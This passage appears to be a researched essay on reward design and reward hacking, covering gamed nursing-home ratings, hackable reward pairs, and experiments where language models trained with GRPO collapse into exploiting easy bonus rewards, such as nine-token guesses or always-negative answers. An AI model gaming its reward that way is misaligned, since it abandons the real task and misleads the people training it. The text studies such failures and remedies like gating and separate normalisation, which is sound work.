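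Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents, of whom 20 take antipsychotics, and two of those 20 are the only residents with schizophrenia. The measure excludes those two, so the home's rate is 18 out of 98, or 18.4 per cent. If the home falsely records schizophrenia for eight more of the residents who take the drugs, its rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11.1 per cent, even though everyone is still taking the same drugs.

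According to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department reported in 2021 that the homes' assessments might not accurately show how many residents were prescribed these drugs. In January 2023 CMS began auditing homes' schizophrenia records. If a home's records are inaccurate, CMS cuts its quality-measures rating to one star for six months, which lowers its overall rating by one star.

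Audits can reach only some homes, so CMS also changed the measure. Since January 2026 it has combined the homes' assessments with insurance claims and used the claims to check the recorded diagnoses. CMS calculated that this would raise the national rate from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent.

Some of this gap could come from honest reporting, because the old assessment covered only the previous seven days and missed prescriptions outside them. CMS doesn't say how much of the difference came from false diagnoses. CMS also overcounted in the new measure by wrongly including some residents with a history of schizophrenia, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* (2026), a notice from the industry's trade association. CMS corrected this in April 2026, with little effect on the ratings.

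CMS will treat falls in the same way from 1 January 2027, when it starts using claims as well as homes' own reports to count residents who suffer a major injury in a fall. It expects to publish the results in October 2027. In *'Little Opportunity to Prepare'* (Skilled Nursing News, 2026), an industry trainer says that a home's figures could worsen without any increase in falls, because homes have little control over how hospitals record diagnoses. That is a fair complaint about accuracy, but the same lack of control makes the measure harder for homes to game.

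Every six months, CMS raises the thresholds for quality-measure stars by half of the latest average improvement in scores. The most recent increase was in July 2026, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. This keeps the top rating from becoming too common, but the thresholds rise whether homes have improved their care or only their paperwork. If the average score rises by 20 points because homes have changed how they record things, the thresholds rise by 10, and a home that has changed nothing may lose a star.

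CMS has also removed measures that no longer distinguish between homes. In 2019 it dropped physical restraint from the star rating because few homes still used restraint much. But measuring a bad practice can keep it rare. By the reasoning of the multitask problem, dropping the measure gives homes less reason to avoid restraint, although inspectors can still penalise it.

On its page *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, CMS warns that no rating can cover everything that matters to a particular person, such as how easily relatives can visit. It says a nearby nursing home may be a better choice than a higher-rated one far away, because visits improve both residents' lives and their care.

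The nursing-home case is the best documented example of gaming among the three, because CMS could check the homes' reports against claims data. It can't be used to determine whether the star ratings have done more good than harm, because CMS rates homes nationwide, leaving no comparable group of unrated homes. Some homes may have cut antipsychotic use because of the rating while others changed only their records, and a national percentage can't separate the two.

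## Does adding components make a reward harder or easier to exploit?

OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' approval to several existing ones, and the model got worse. The physiotherapy robot's designers added a term for exertion to keep it from pushing patients towards injury. An extra component can thus cause a failure or guard against one, and researchers have made general arguments for both effects.

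### The case for more components

If the care agent earned reward only for contact, it could chatter all day without losing any reward. If the reward also includes mood, the agent loses reward when it irritates the person. Tricks that raise one reading often leave the others unchanged or lower them, so a trick should earn a smaller share of the total when there are several components. Optimisation pressure is then spread across several measures, which might weaken the effect of Goodhart's law.

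This argument holds only if the components are fairly independent, because a trick that raises one of two overlapping readings may raise the other too. Something must also stop any one component from dominating the total, and a weighted sum doesn't do that. The chattering agent gained 0.5 in contact and lost 0.1 in mood, so the loss would have outweighed the gain only if mood had more than five times the weight of contact.

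A related idea, which Wang and colleagues include among the main remedies for reward hacking, is to split one coarse reward into finer signals that a designer can check. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. It compares two copies of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained on a single learned score and the other on three scores learned from the same data, which roughly tracked helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With an adjustment for length, a judge preferred the second copy's answers to a set of reference answers 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.9 per cent for the first copy. The second copy's answers were also about 15 per cent shorter, so padding does not explain its higher score.

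Umer and colleagues explain this with an inequality. An answer that gains on one score and loses on the other two gets a lower total if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. That is true of any weighted sum, so the number of scores can't be the whole explanation. Their method also puts the three scores on a common scale and shifts weight away from any score that starts to dominate. The experiment therefore supports combining several components with safeguards that keep any one of them from dominating. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, whose preferences are also a proxy.

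### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising one reward could make things worse according to another. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then raises the first and lowers the second.

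In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Adding the bedroom to the reward solves the problem, even though the kitchen is still missing. Any change that raises this reward gains at least one clean room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

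But this depends on the rooms having similar values. If the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, even a reward that counts all three equally is hackable. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the kitchen clean.

Two different weightings of the same components usually form a hackable pair because they imply different exchange rates between the components. In R, 1.5 units of contact make up for the loss of one unit of mood. Under the person's own weights in the earlier example, 0.4 for mood and 0.1 for contact, it would take four. Giving up one unit of mood for between 1.5 and 4 units of contact therefore raises R and lowers the true value. For example, giving up 0.1 of mood for 0.25 of contact changes R by −0.03 + 0.05 = +0.02 and the true value by −0.04 + 0.025 = −0.015.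 The pair is unhackable only if the agent can't make such trades, perhaps because mood and contact always rise and fall together.

An agent that can choose its actions at random can trade one reward against another in far more ways. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Because of this, if two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in the action probabilities will raise one and lower the other. The result also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. If the agent instead has a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot does, there are always some unhackable pairs that rank policies differently and in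 which neither reward is constant.

By this standard, adding components achieves little unless the designer gets every component's relative weight right. Skalse and colleagues concede that the standard may be too strict, since it counts harmful changes that the agent would never find or that are too small to matter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under an ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving.

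The two definitions can give different results for the care agent. With the person's weights above, an agent that spent its six hours on contact raised the true value by 0.06, out of a possible 0.12. R and the true value are a hackable pair. But if the contact is real company, the person is better off than before, so the agent is not hacking its reward under the looser definition.

### An easy reward beside a hard one

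Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that combining rewards can cause a failure even when each reward measures something worthwhile. They study language models trained by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a score. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers in a group of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, their advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58 respectively.

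Their mathematical model has two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward for a short one. The language model can do nothing useful, make an easy attempt at the auxiliary reward, or make a hard attempt at the primary one. The compatibility η is the chance that an attempt of either kind earns both rewards. The success rate ρ is the chance that a hard attempt earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

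| Rewards earned | Easy attempt | Hard attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both | η | η |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Now suppose the aggregation rule f treats the two rewards alike, as a sum with equal weights does. Both attempts earn the two rewards together equally often, so those cases cancel. In the remaining 1 − η of cases, the easy attempt always earns one reward, while the hard attempt earns one only with probability ρ. The difference in expected reward is therefore

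E[easy] − E[hard] = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. By Theorem 1, GRPO will then train the model to make only easy attempts, even if it starts out making mostly hard ones. The proof follows the average update at each step and ignores the randomness of real training.

The theorem applies even when the hard attempt nearly always works. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard attempt earns the primary reward 91 per cent of the time and the easy attempt only 10 per cent. Yet the plain sum averages 1.10 for the easy attempt and 1.01 for the hard one, so maximising it sacrifices most of the correct answers for a gain of 0.09. Li and colleagues simulated this case with a model that initially made hard attempts 45 per cent of the time and easy ones 5 per cent. Hard attempts became more common at first, so the reward would have seemed to work early in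 training, but easy attempts later took over.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on how much people value each reward. If the true weights are w_P on the primary reward and w_A on the auxiliary reward, the easy attempt is worse only when ρw_P > w_A. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the switch lowers the true value from 0.83 to 0.19. This loss of 0.64 is within the earlier limit on the harm from wrong weights, which is 0.8 here because equal weights are off by 0.4 on each component.

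Giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight works for an agent that simply follows expected reward, as long as the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is below ρ. It can fail under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose none of eight answers is correct, and two of them earn a brevity bonus of 0.1. Those two get advantages of 1.73, the same as if the bonus had been 1. Groups with no correct answer are common when questions are hard. In a simulation with ρ = 0.3 and a model that already favoured easy attempts, the easy attempt came to dominate even when its reward was a thousandth of the primary one.

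### What happened in training

Li and colleagues tested this on two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using hard mathematics problems. One bonus was for answers shorter than 200 tokens, and some correct solutions are that short. The other was for a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5 per cent of the problems. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved within four tries.

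| Reward in training | 1.7B, brevity bonus | 4B, brevity bonus | 1.7B, negative bonus | 4B, negative bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Correctness and bonus, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Correctness 0.9, bonus 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |

With equal weights and the brevity bonus, the average answer shrank to nine tokens, enough for little more than a guessed number. The larger model's guesses still beat its answers before training, probably because the earlier answers often hit the 512-token limit.

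Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative bonus with the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with the model giving almost only negative answers. In these runs, 2 to 3 per cent of single tries were correct, compared with 31 per cent after training on correctness alone.

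The collapses under equal and unequal weights have different causes. When the smaller model was trained with equal weights and the negative bonus, 2.1 per cent of its answers were correct and 99.9 per cent were negative, for an average reward of 0.51. The model trained on correctness alone would have earned only 0.17 under the same weights, so the collapse did maximise the reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed model earned about 0.12, while the correctness-only model would have earned 0.28, so an agent that was good at maximising this weighted sum would not have collapsed. The cause in that case was GRPO's normalisation, which a designer who studied only the weights would have missed.

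The same thing happened with computer programs. When the larger model earned a bonus for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the share of problems it solved in four tries fell from 0.593 to 0.108. A milder speed bonus, which some correct programs could earn, reduced it to 0.350.

The most direct evidence that more components can do more harm comes from runs that combined correctness with both mathematics bonuses. The larger model got 50 per cent of single tries right after training on correctness alone, 21 per cent with the brevity bonus added, and 3 per cent with the bonus for negative answers added. With both bonuses it got 2 per cent. It learned to be brief first, then to give negative answers.

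Not every model collapsed. With equal weights and a brevity bonus for staying under 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within the limit and still got more than half its answers right, compared with 77 per cent when rewarded for correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the negative bonus was about as accurate as its correctness-only counterpart for most of training, but its accuracy then fell to 4 per cent, so it would have looked safe in a short trial.

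These bonuses are artificial, since nobody would choose to reward negative answers, although a faulty grading program might do so by accident. The rewards are also all or nothing, a program can check the answers, and one component is clearly the main one. Giving the bonus only for correct answers avoided most of the damage, so the bonuses had not made the problems themselves harder to learn.

### Interference between ordinary objectives

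Lu and Jiang test more ordinary combinations, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. They define interference as a clear fall in one objective from its peak while another improves. Interference occurred in 19 of their 30 main runs on a mathematics benchmark, and accuracy fell in all 19. Eighteen of those 19 runs used two versions of the same older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

To check whether unstable training alone explained the fall in accuracy, Lu and Jiang trained the older model with accuracy as its only reward. Accuracy finished at 0.535, down 0.06 from its peak. When the reward also included clarity and brevity, accuracy finished at 0.359, down 0.14 from its peak. More than half of the 0.14 fall therefore came from combining the objectives.

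On a summarising task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the source text dropped from 0.24 to 0.05, while their faithfulness rose because a summary of a few words can make few false claims. Both measures are reasonable, but a model can score well on faithfulness by writing almost nothing.

The same older model improved in both accuracy and clarity when it trained on easier, school-level problems. This fits Li and colleagues' model, in which the easy attempt has less of an advantage when the hard one usually succeeds. It also fits Lu and Jiang's own theory, which suggests that training can stall on easy objectives when a model gives the best answer a low probability. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that fixed weights steer training towards components that are easier to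 satisfy or give reward more often, even when every component is meaningful.

### When an extra component helps

In the care example, contact is the easy component and health the hard one. Suppose that each day the agent can either chatter or run an exercise programme, and that health and contact are each either 0 or 1. Chatter always raises contact. Let the compatibility be 0.1 and the programme's success rate 0.3. With the usual weights, and counting only the difference in mood between the two plans, the expected rewards are as follows.

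| Components in the reward | Chatter | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.040 | 0.148 |
| Health and contact | 0.240 | 0.168 |
| Health, contact and mood, if chatter lowers mood by 0.1 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| Health, contact and mood, if chatter lowers mood by 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.168 |

An agent rewarded only for health runs the exercise programme. Adding contact to the reward makes it switch to chatter, even though health has twice the weight. It would stay with exercise only if the programme succeeded more than half the time. Adding mood as well brings the agent back to exercise, but only if the chatter annoys the person enough.

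An extra component helps when exploiting the other components lowers its score by enough to cancel the gain. It hurts when it offers an easy gain that draws the agent away from something harder and more valuable. The same two components can help or hurt, depending on which came first. Adding a brevity reward to a correctness reward ruined the model, but a designer who had started with brevity alone and added correctness would have had little to lose.

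The switch from exercise to contact isn't always a mistake. If the contact were with friends, and the person really valued it half as much as health, the agent would be right to choose it over a programme that works 30 per cent of the time. Real health readings also rise gradually, so the agent would earn some reward for partial progress, which the all-or-nothing model leaves out. But exercise takes weeks to improve health, while minutes of conversation count on the same day, so an agent that discounts future rewards would lean further towards contact.

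Mood can restrain the agent only while the agent can't fake the mood reading. If flattery kept the reading at 1, both options would earn the same 0.3 for mood, the comparison would again be 0.240 against 0.168, and the agent would go back to chattering.

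## Which other ways of combining the components do better?

In a weighted sum, a gain in contact offsets a loss of health at the same rate whether the person is well or gravely ill. Other aggregation rules require a larger gain to offset the same loss as a component runs low, or allow no gain to offset it. Two people in the care example show the difference. Person A has readings of 0.9 for health, mood and contact but 0.1 for hygiene, while person B has 0.7 for all four.

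| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.4h + 0.3m + 0.2s + 0.1y | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean | h⁰·⁴ × m⁰·³ × s⁰·² × y⁰·¹ | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Equal-weight geometric mean | fourth root of h × m × s × y | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | lowest of h, m, s and y | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A rule that puts B first isn't necessarily an improvement on the sum, because it isn't obvious which person is better off. If hygiene matters only for health and comfort, A is probably doing well and the sum is right. But if A is ashamed of no longer being able to climb into the bath, B may be better off.

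### Geometric means and the minimum

A weighted geometric mean raises each reading to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The exchange rate between two components then depends on their levels. One unit of health is worth

(0.4/0.1) × (y/h)

units of hygiene, at least for small changes. For person B this is 4, as in the sum, but for person A it is only 0.44, because hygiene is scarce. A still comes out slightly ahead of B because hygiene has so little weight. A would fall behind if that weight rose above about 0.11, or if A's hygiene reading dropped below about 0.07.

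A weighted geometric mean avoids the abrupt switches that a sum produces, because each rise in contact makes the next one count for less. An agent with six hours to spend on the middling day gives four to contact and two to mood, instead of all six to contact. Changing the weights from 0.33 for mood and 0.17 for contact to 0.34 and 0.16 cuts the time for contact from 2.8 hours to 2.4, whereas under the sum it cut that time from six hours to none. Unlike any weighted sum, a geometric mean can also select the mixture of exercise and visits at (0.45, 0.45), because both extremes contain a zero and so score zero.

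That treatment of zeros is also the rule's main weakness. If the bathroom sensor breaks and reports y = 0, the whole score is 0 whatever happens to the person, and the agent has no reason to do anything. A designer can prevent this by setting a small minimum for readings, but the choice of minimum affects the score. With a minimum of 0.01, the worst hygiene reading multiplies the score by 0.63, while with a minimum of 0.1 it multiplies the score by 0.79.

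The minimum goes further and depends only on the lowest reading. If someone with incurable heart disease has a health reading of 0.2, and that is their lowest, no improvement in mood or company would raise the score. Because the minimum has no weights, the scale chosen for each component determines which reading is lowest. On the middling day, contact is lowest at 0.4, but if s reached 1 at 120 minutes of conversation instead of 240, contact would be 0.8 and mood would be lowest.

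None of these rules corrects an inaccurate reading. The chattering agent, which raised contact but lowered mood, would still raise the weighted geometric mean from 0.57 to 0.63. Rules that give more weight to the lowest reading can even increase the reward for cheating. If the agent runs the tap to raise person A's hygiene reading from 0.1 to 0.3, its reward rises by 0.02 under the weighted sum, 0.08 under the weighted geometric mean and 0.20 under the minimum.

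### Softer forms of the minimum

Some rules lie between the sum and the minimum. A soft minimum (maximising one is called soft maximin) applies an exponential to each reading, so that low readings count for far more than high ones:

−(1/k) × ln[0.4 exp(−kh) + 0.3 exp(−km) + 0.2 exp(−ks) + 0.1 exp(−ky)]

When k is close to zero, this rule is almost the weighted sum, and as k grows it approaches the minimum. Person B scores 0.70 at any k. Person A scores 0.78 at k = 1, 0.53 at k = 5 and 0.22 at k = 20. The score doesn't fall to zero when one sensor fails, but the designer has to pick k, and A ranks above B only when k is below about 2.5.

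Loss-averse rules measure each reading from a reference point and weight shortfalls more heavily than gains. One version adds ln(1 + x) to the total for a gain of x and subtracts exp(x) − 1 for a shortfall of x. Each extra unit of gain therefore adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of shortfall subtracts more.

The weakness is that the ranking depends on the choice of unit. With a reference point of 0.5 and the usual weights, person A scores 0.25 and person B scores 0.18 if one unit is the whole scale from 0 to 1. If one unit is a tenth of the scale, A scores −3.9 and B scores 1.1, so a designer who changed the unit for convenience would reverse the ranking.

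### Priorities and limits

A lexicographic order ranks the components and compares options on the second only when they tie on the first, as a dictionary does with letters. With health first, A beats B regardless of hygiene. Sensor readings are rarely exactly equal, so an agent following this order would give up a month of visits for an extra 0.001 of health.

The usual fix is to set a threshold for each component. Health might count first, but only up to 0.6, followed by hygiene, up to 0.3. A and B then tie on health, and B wins on hygiene. But for a person whose health can't reach 0.6, the agent would never move on to hygiene.

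A constraint sets a limit, and the sum ranks the plans that meet it. For example, the agent might maximise R among plans that keep every reading at 0.3 or above. This excludes A's situation and accepts B's. The designer only has to say what is unacceptable, which is easier than deciding how much gain in one reading makes up for each possible loss in another, and can still reward improvements above the limit. However, the cutoff is abrupt, since a reading of 0.29 disqualifies a plan that 0.31 would allow. Sometimes no plan meets every limit, so the designer also needs a rule for that case.

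Training methods often turn a limit into an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises R minus λ times the shortfall, and the method raises λ while the agent is breaking the limit and lowers it when the agent is inside the limit. At any one moment, an agent that is breaking the limit is maximising a weighted sum with an unusual weight, so it can fail in the same ways as an agent trained on any other weighted sum.

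### How Welfare Quality scores a farm

Welfare Quality, a European research project on farm animals, needed a rule that let a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, but only to a limited extent. Its *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) scores a farm from 0 to 100 on up to twelve criteria, such as absence of injuries and absence of disease. It then uses a formula called the Choquet integral to combine these into four scores, for feeding, housing, health and behaviour.

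The calculation starts with the lowest score. It then adds the gap between that score and the next lowest, multiplied by the capacity of the remaining criteria, which is a number assigned to them as a group. It repeats this step up to the highest score, dropping the lowest-scoring criterion from the group each time.

Feeding has only two criteria, absence of hunger and absence of thirst. For beef cattle their capacities are 0.08 and 0.26. A farm that scores 25 for hunger and 75 for thirst gets

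25 + 0.26 × (75 − 25) = 38

With the scores reversed, it gets 25 + 0.08 × 50 = 29, because a good record on hunger makes up for less. A farm with 50 on both gets 50. No weighted average could do this, since whatever it took from one of the uneven farms it would give to the other. With two criteria, the formula amounts to

0.08 × hunger + 0.26 × thirst + 0.66 × the lower of the two

so most of the weight falls on whichever criterion is worse.

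Welfare Quality's formula lets a high score on one criterion partly compensate for a low score on another. A farm that scores 30 on both hunger and thirst gets a combined score of 30, which would rise to 38 if its hunger score fell to 25 and its thirst score rose to 75. Welfare Quality is therefore wrong to describe the criteria as unable to compensate for one another. *Overall assessment of animal welfare*, a paper on the project's method, says more accurately that the formula strongly limits compensation.

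For person A in the care example, the integral gives 0.1 + 0.8 × c, where c is the capacity of health, mood and contact together. If c is 0.9, A scores 0.82, the same as under the weighted sum. A scores lower than B if c is below 0.75, and scores 0.5 if c is 0.5. By choosing c, the designer decides how good a life can be without hygiene.

This method requires more such decisions than a weighted sum. Four components need 14 capacities, one for each single component, pair and trio, whereas a weighted sum needs three free weights. The researchers fitted the capacities to the judgements of experts, some of whom scored imaginary farms. The researchers acknowledge that no gold standard for overall animal welfare exists, so a good fit means agreement with experts and can't show that the cattle on high-scoring farms live better.

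The last step sets minimum scores for each category. An "excellent" farm needs more than 80 on two of the four scores and more than 55 on the others. An "enhanced" farm needs more than 55 on two and more than 20 on the others. The assessors allow shortfalls of up to 5 points. A farm with 90, 90, 90 and 10 would rank as "acceptable", the category below "enhanced", while a farm with 70 on all four would be "enhanced".

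### The Human Development Index changes its formula

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced a sum with a product in an index that governments watch closely. The Human Development Index scores countries on life expectancy, education and income per head, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1, with income entering as a logarithm. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets the two formulas side by side. With L, E and Y for the three scaled components, they are

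old index = (L + E + Y)/3

new index = cube root of L × E × Y

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic ought to give health more emphasis than before. The old formula could not reflect this because it traded off the scaled components at constant rates.

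But the same property lowers the value of health where income is even scarcer than health. In a country with L = 0.5 and Y = 0.01, a fall of 0.01 in L is offset under the old formula by a rise of 0.01 in Y. Under the new one, a rise of about 0.0002 is enough, because it increases Y by the same proportion as L has fallen.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per head would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in each country's index score. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, this was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3 per cent of average income. In Liberia it was $5.51, or 1.7 per cent, and in the richest countries about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a head and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's score.

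The Human Development Index valued a year of life over 17,000 times more highly in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher. The old formula had already put a low value on life in poor countries, but the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of life in all but eight of 169 countries. The index's scales also got new upper and lower limits in 2010, but Ravallion found that these alone did not cause the large fall. The new formula had the opposite effect on education, valuing extra schooling at many times its economic return (Ravallion, 2012, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*).

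Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to form and follow a worthwhile plan of life, rather than utility. Extra income greatly expands those opportunities in a poor country but barely does so in a rich one, so a rich country would need an enormous sum to make up for a lost year. Rodríguez also pointed out that the new formula made little difference to Africa's standing. The average for sub-Saharan Africa was 62.3 per cent of the world average and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old formula.

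This explains why the figure for rich countries is so high, but not why the figure for poor countries fell, since income entered as a logarithm both before and after 2010. Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that the weight on longevity itself had dropped substantially in poor countries. He added that anyone who rejects perfect substitution already cares about trade-offs and can't dismiss them as irrelevant to the index. Ravallion seems to be right on both points.

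Ravallion agreed that the old sum was a poor formula but preferred a different replacement from the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. With square roots, the country above would need a rise of about 0.0015 in Y to make up for the fall in L, seven times as much as under the geometric mean. The index also doesn't fall to zero when a single component does.

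Zambrano (2014), in *An axiomatization of the human development index*, found that the new official Human Development Index penalises uneven development, which the old one did not, but ranks most countries in much the same way. In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (2017), Zambrano compared the new index with Chakravarty's indices and found that Chakravarty's have more sensible trade-offs, but the official index produces more sensible rankings. Zambrano traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without these faults, asking the public what the trade-offs should be.

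For a care agent, the trade-offs between components matter more than how the formula ranks people, because the agent chooses between small changes in one person's life. Each choice depends on how much gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. Under the weighted geometric mean, a rise in person A's hygiene from 0.1 to 0.16 would make up for a fall in health from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the weighted sum, hygiene would have to rise by 0.4. A designer who adopted the geometric mean to protect people from neglect would have made it much easier for the agent to sacrifice A's health for better hygiene.

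### Normalising each reward separately

A rule can rank outcomes sensibly and still train an agent badly, because the training method processes the scores further. GRPO, for example, normally adds up each answer's rewards before comparing the answers in a group.

Liu and colleagues show how adding rewards before normalising them loses information, using an example in which a model writes two answers and each can earn two all-or-nothing rewards. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which doubles along with the gap between the totals. GDPO normalises each reward before adding, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41 and the better answer is reinforced more strongly. GDPO then rescales the advantages across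 the whole batch of questions, which keeps them from growing as designers add rewards.

A simpler idea is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task in which a small model had to call software tools correctly and in a set format. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as before but scored 0 per cent on format, compared with 76 per cent under GRPO and 81 per cent under GDPO.

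In the mathematics experiments with a 4,000-token limit, separate normalisation did not stop models from favouring the easier length reward at first. Under both methods, models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped more. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on AIME problems.

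| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the two changes together beat the untrained model on accuracy, and they still shortened most of the long answers. The weights also began to work as a designer would expect. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily lengthened the answers.

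### Crediting the secondary reward only when the primary one is met

Li and colleagues turn this condition into a general rule, or gate. If p is the primary reward and a the auxiliary one, each either 0 or 1, the model receives

p × (1 + λa)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer of any length earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. An answer that earns only the auxiliary reward therefore scores the same as a complete failure, so it can never have a positive advantage. In a simplified setting with easy and hard attempts, GRPO provably trains the model to make only hard attempts. This holds for any positive λ and any starting point, as long as hard attempts sometimes succeed.

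They compared the gate with other rules on Qwen3-4B, again with the bonus for answers under 200 tokens.

| Rule | Problems solved within four tries | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Limit with an adjustable penalty | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
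| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |

The gate made answers 44 per cent shorter with some loss of accuracy, while all the rules below it in the table led to bare guesses. With the gate and the bonus for negative answers, the model solved 63.2 per cent of the problems, practically the same as with correctness alone. The gate also preserved accuracy on programming tasks when the reward included a bonus for speed.

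The collapse of the minimum is the most surprising result, because the minimum gives no credit for brevity alone. But it gives none for correctness alone either, so a long, correct solution earns nothing, just like a wrong one. In the simplified model, the easy and hard attempts then have exactly the same expected reward, so the reward doesn't favour the hard one. A nine-token guess was right about a fifth of the time, and every right guess earned the full reward. The gate differs from the minimum only in giving some reward for a correct answer that is too long.

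The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the results for GDPO. That row is for MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, but lacks the final rescaling. The difference in results is more likely due to the length limit than to the missing rescaling. A model can work through many competition problems in 4,000 tokens but few in 200, so the two rewards were much easier to earn together in the earlier experiment.

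Someone still has to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues do this by training the model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes its behaviour least, on the theory that a reward that can be gamed will make a model behave strangely. In mathematics, training on an auxiliary reward changed the models' behaviour 2.8 to 23 times as much as training on correctness, so the test selected correctness every time. They warn that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. A broken sensor that always reported 1 would pass the test because it would give an agent no reason to change its behaviour.

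The gate suits a task with one main aim and some extras, but a person's life has several main aims. Suppose the designer made health primary and rewarded h × (1 + s)/2, where h is the health reading and s is the contact reading. An extra 0.1 of contact would add 0.045 to the reward for someone with a health reading of 0.9, but only 0.015 for someone at 0.3. Contact would count for a third as much when the person was ill, which is the same problem the Human Development Index has. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary rewards, or none, to future work.

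### A safety veto in dementia care

Song and colleagues combined several of these ideas to train a language model to act as a dementia caregiver. Their method, T²-GRPO, uses ranked scores, turn-by-turn rewards for easing the patient's distress and resistance, and a safety veto that replaces all other reward with a fixed penalty after a violation. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B with different parts of the method and tested them on 200 new scenarios.

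| Training | Care quality, from 0 to 1 | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards summed, GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn-by-turn rewards, no veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Replacing the summed reward with GDPO improved both quality and safety. Adding only the veto to GDPO cut violations by nearly two-thirds but slightly lowered the quality of care. Song and colleagues think the veto made the agent cautious without showing it how to do better. When ranks and turn-by-turn rewards were also added, the veto did not lower quality. The veto accounts for most of the gain in safety, since violations stayed at 6.8 per cent without it.

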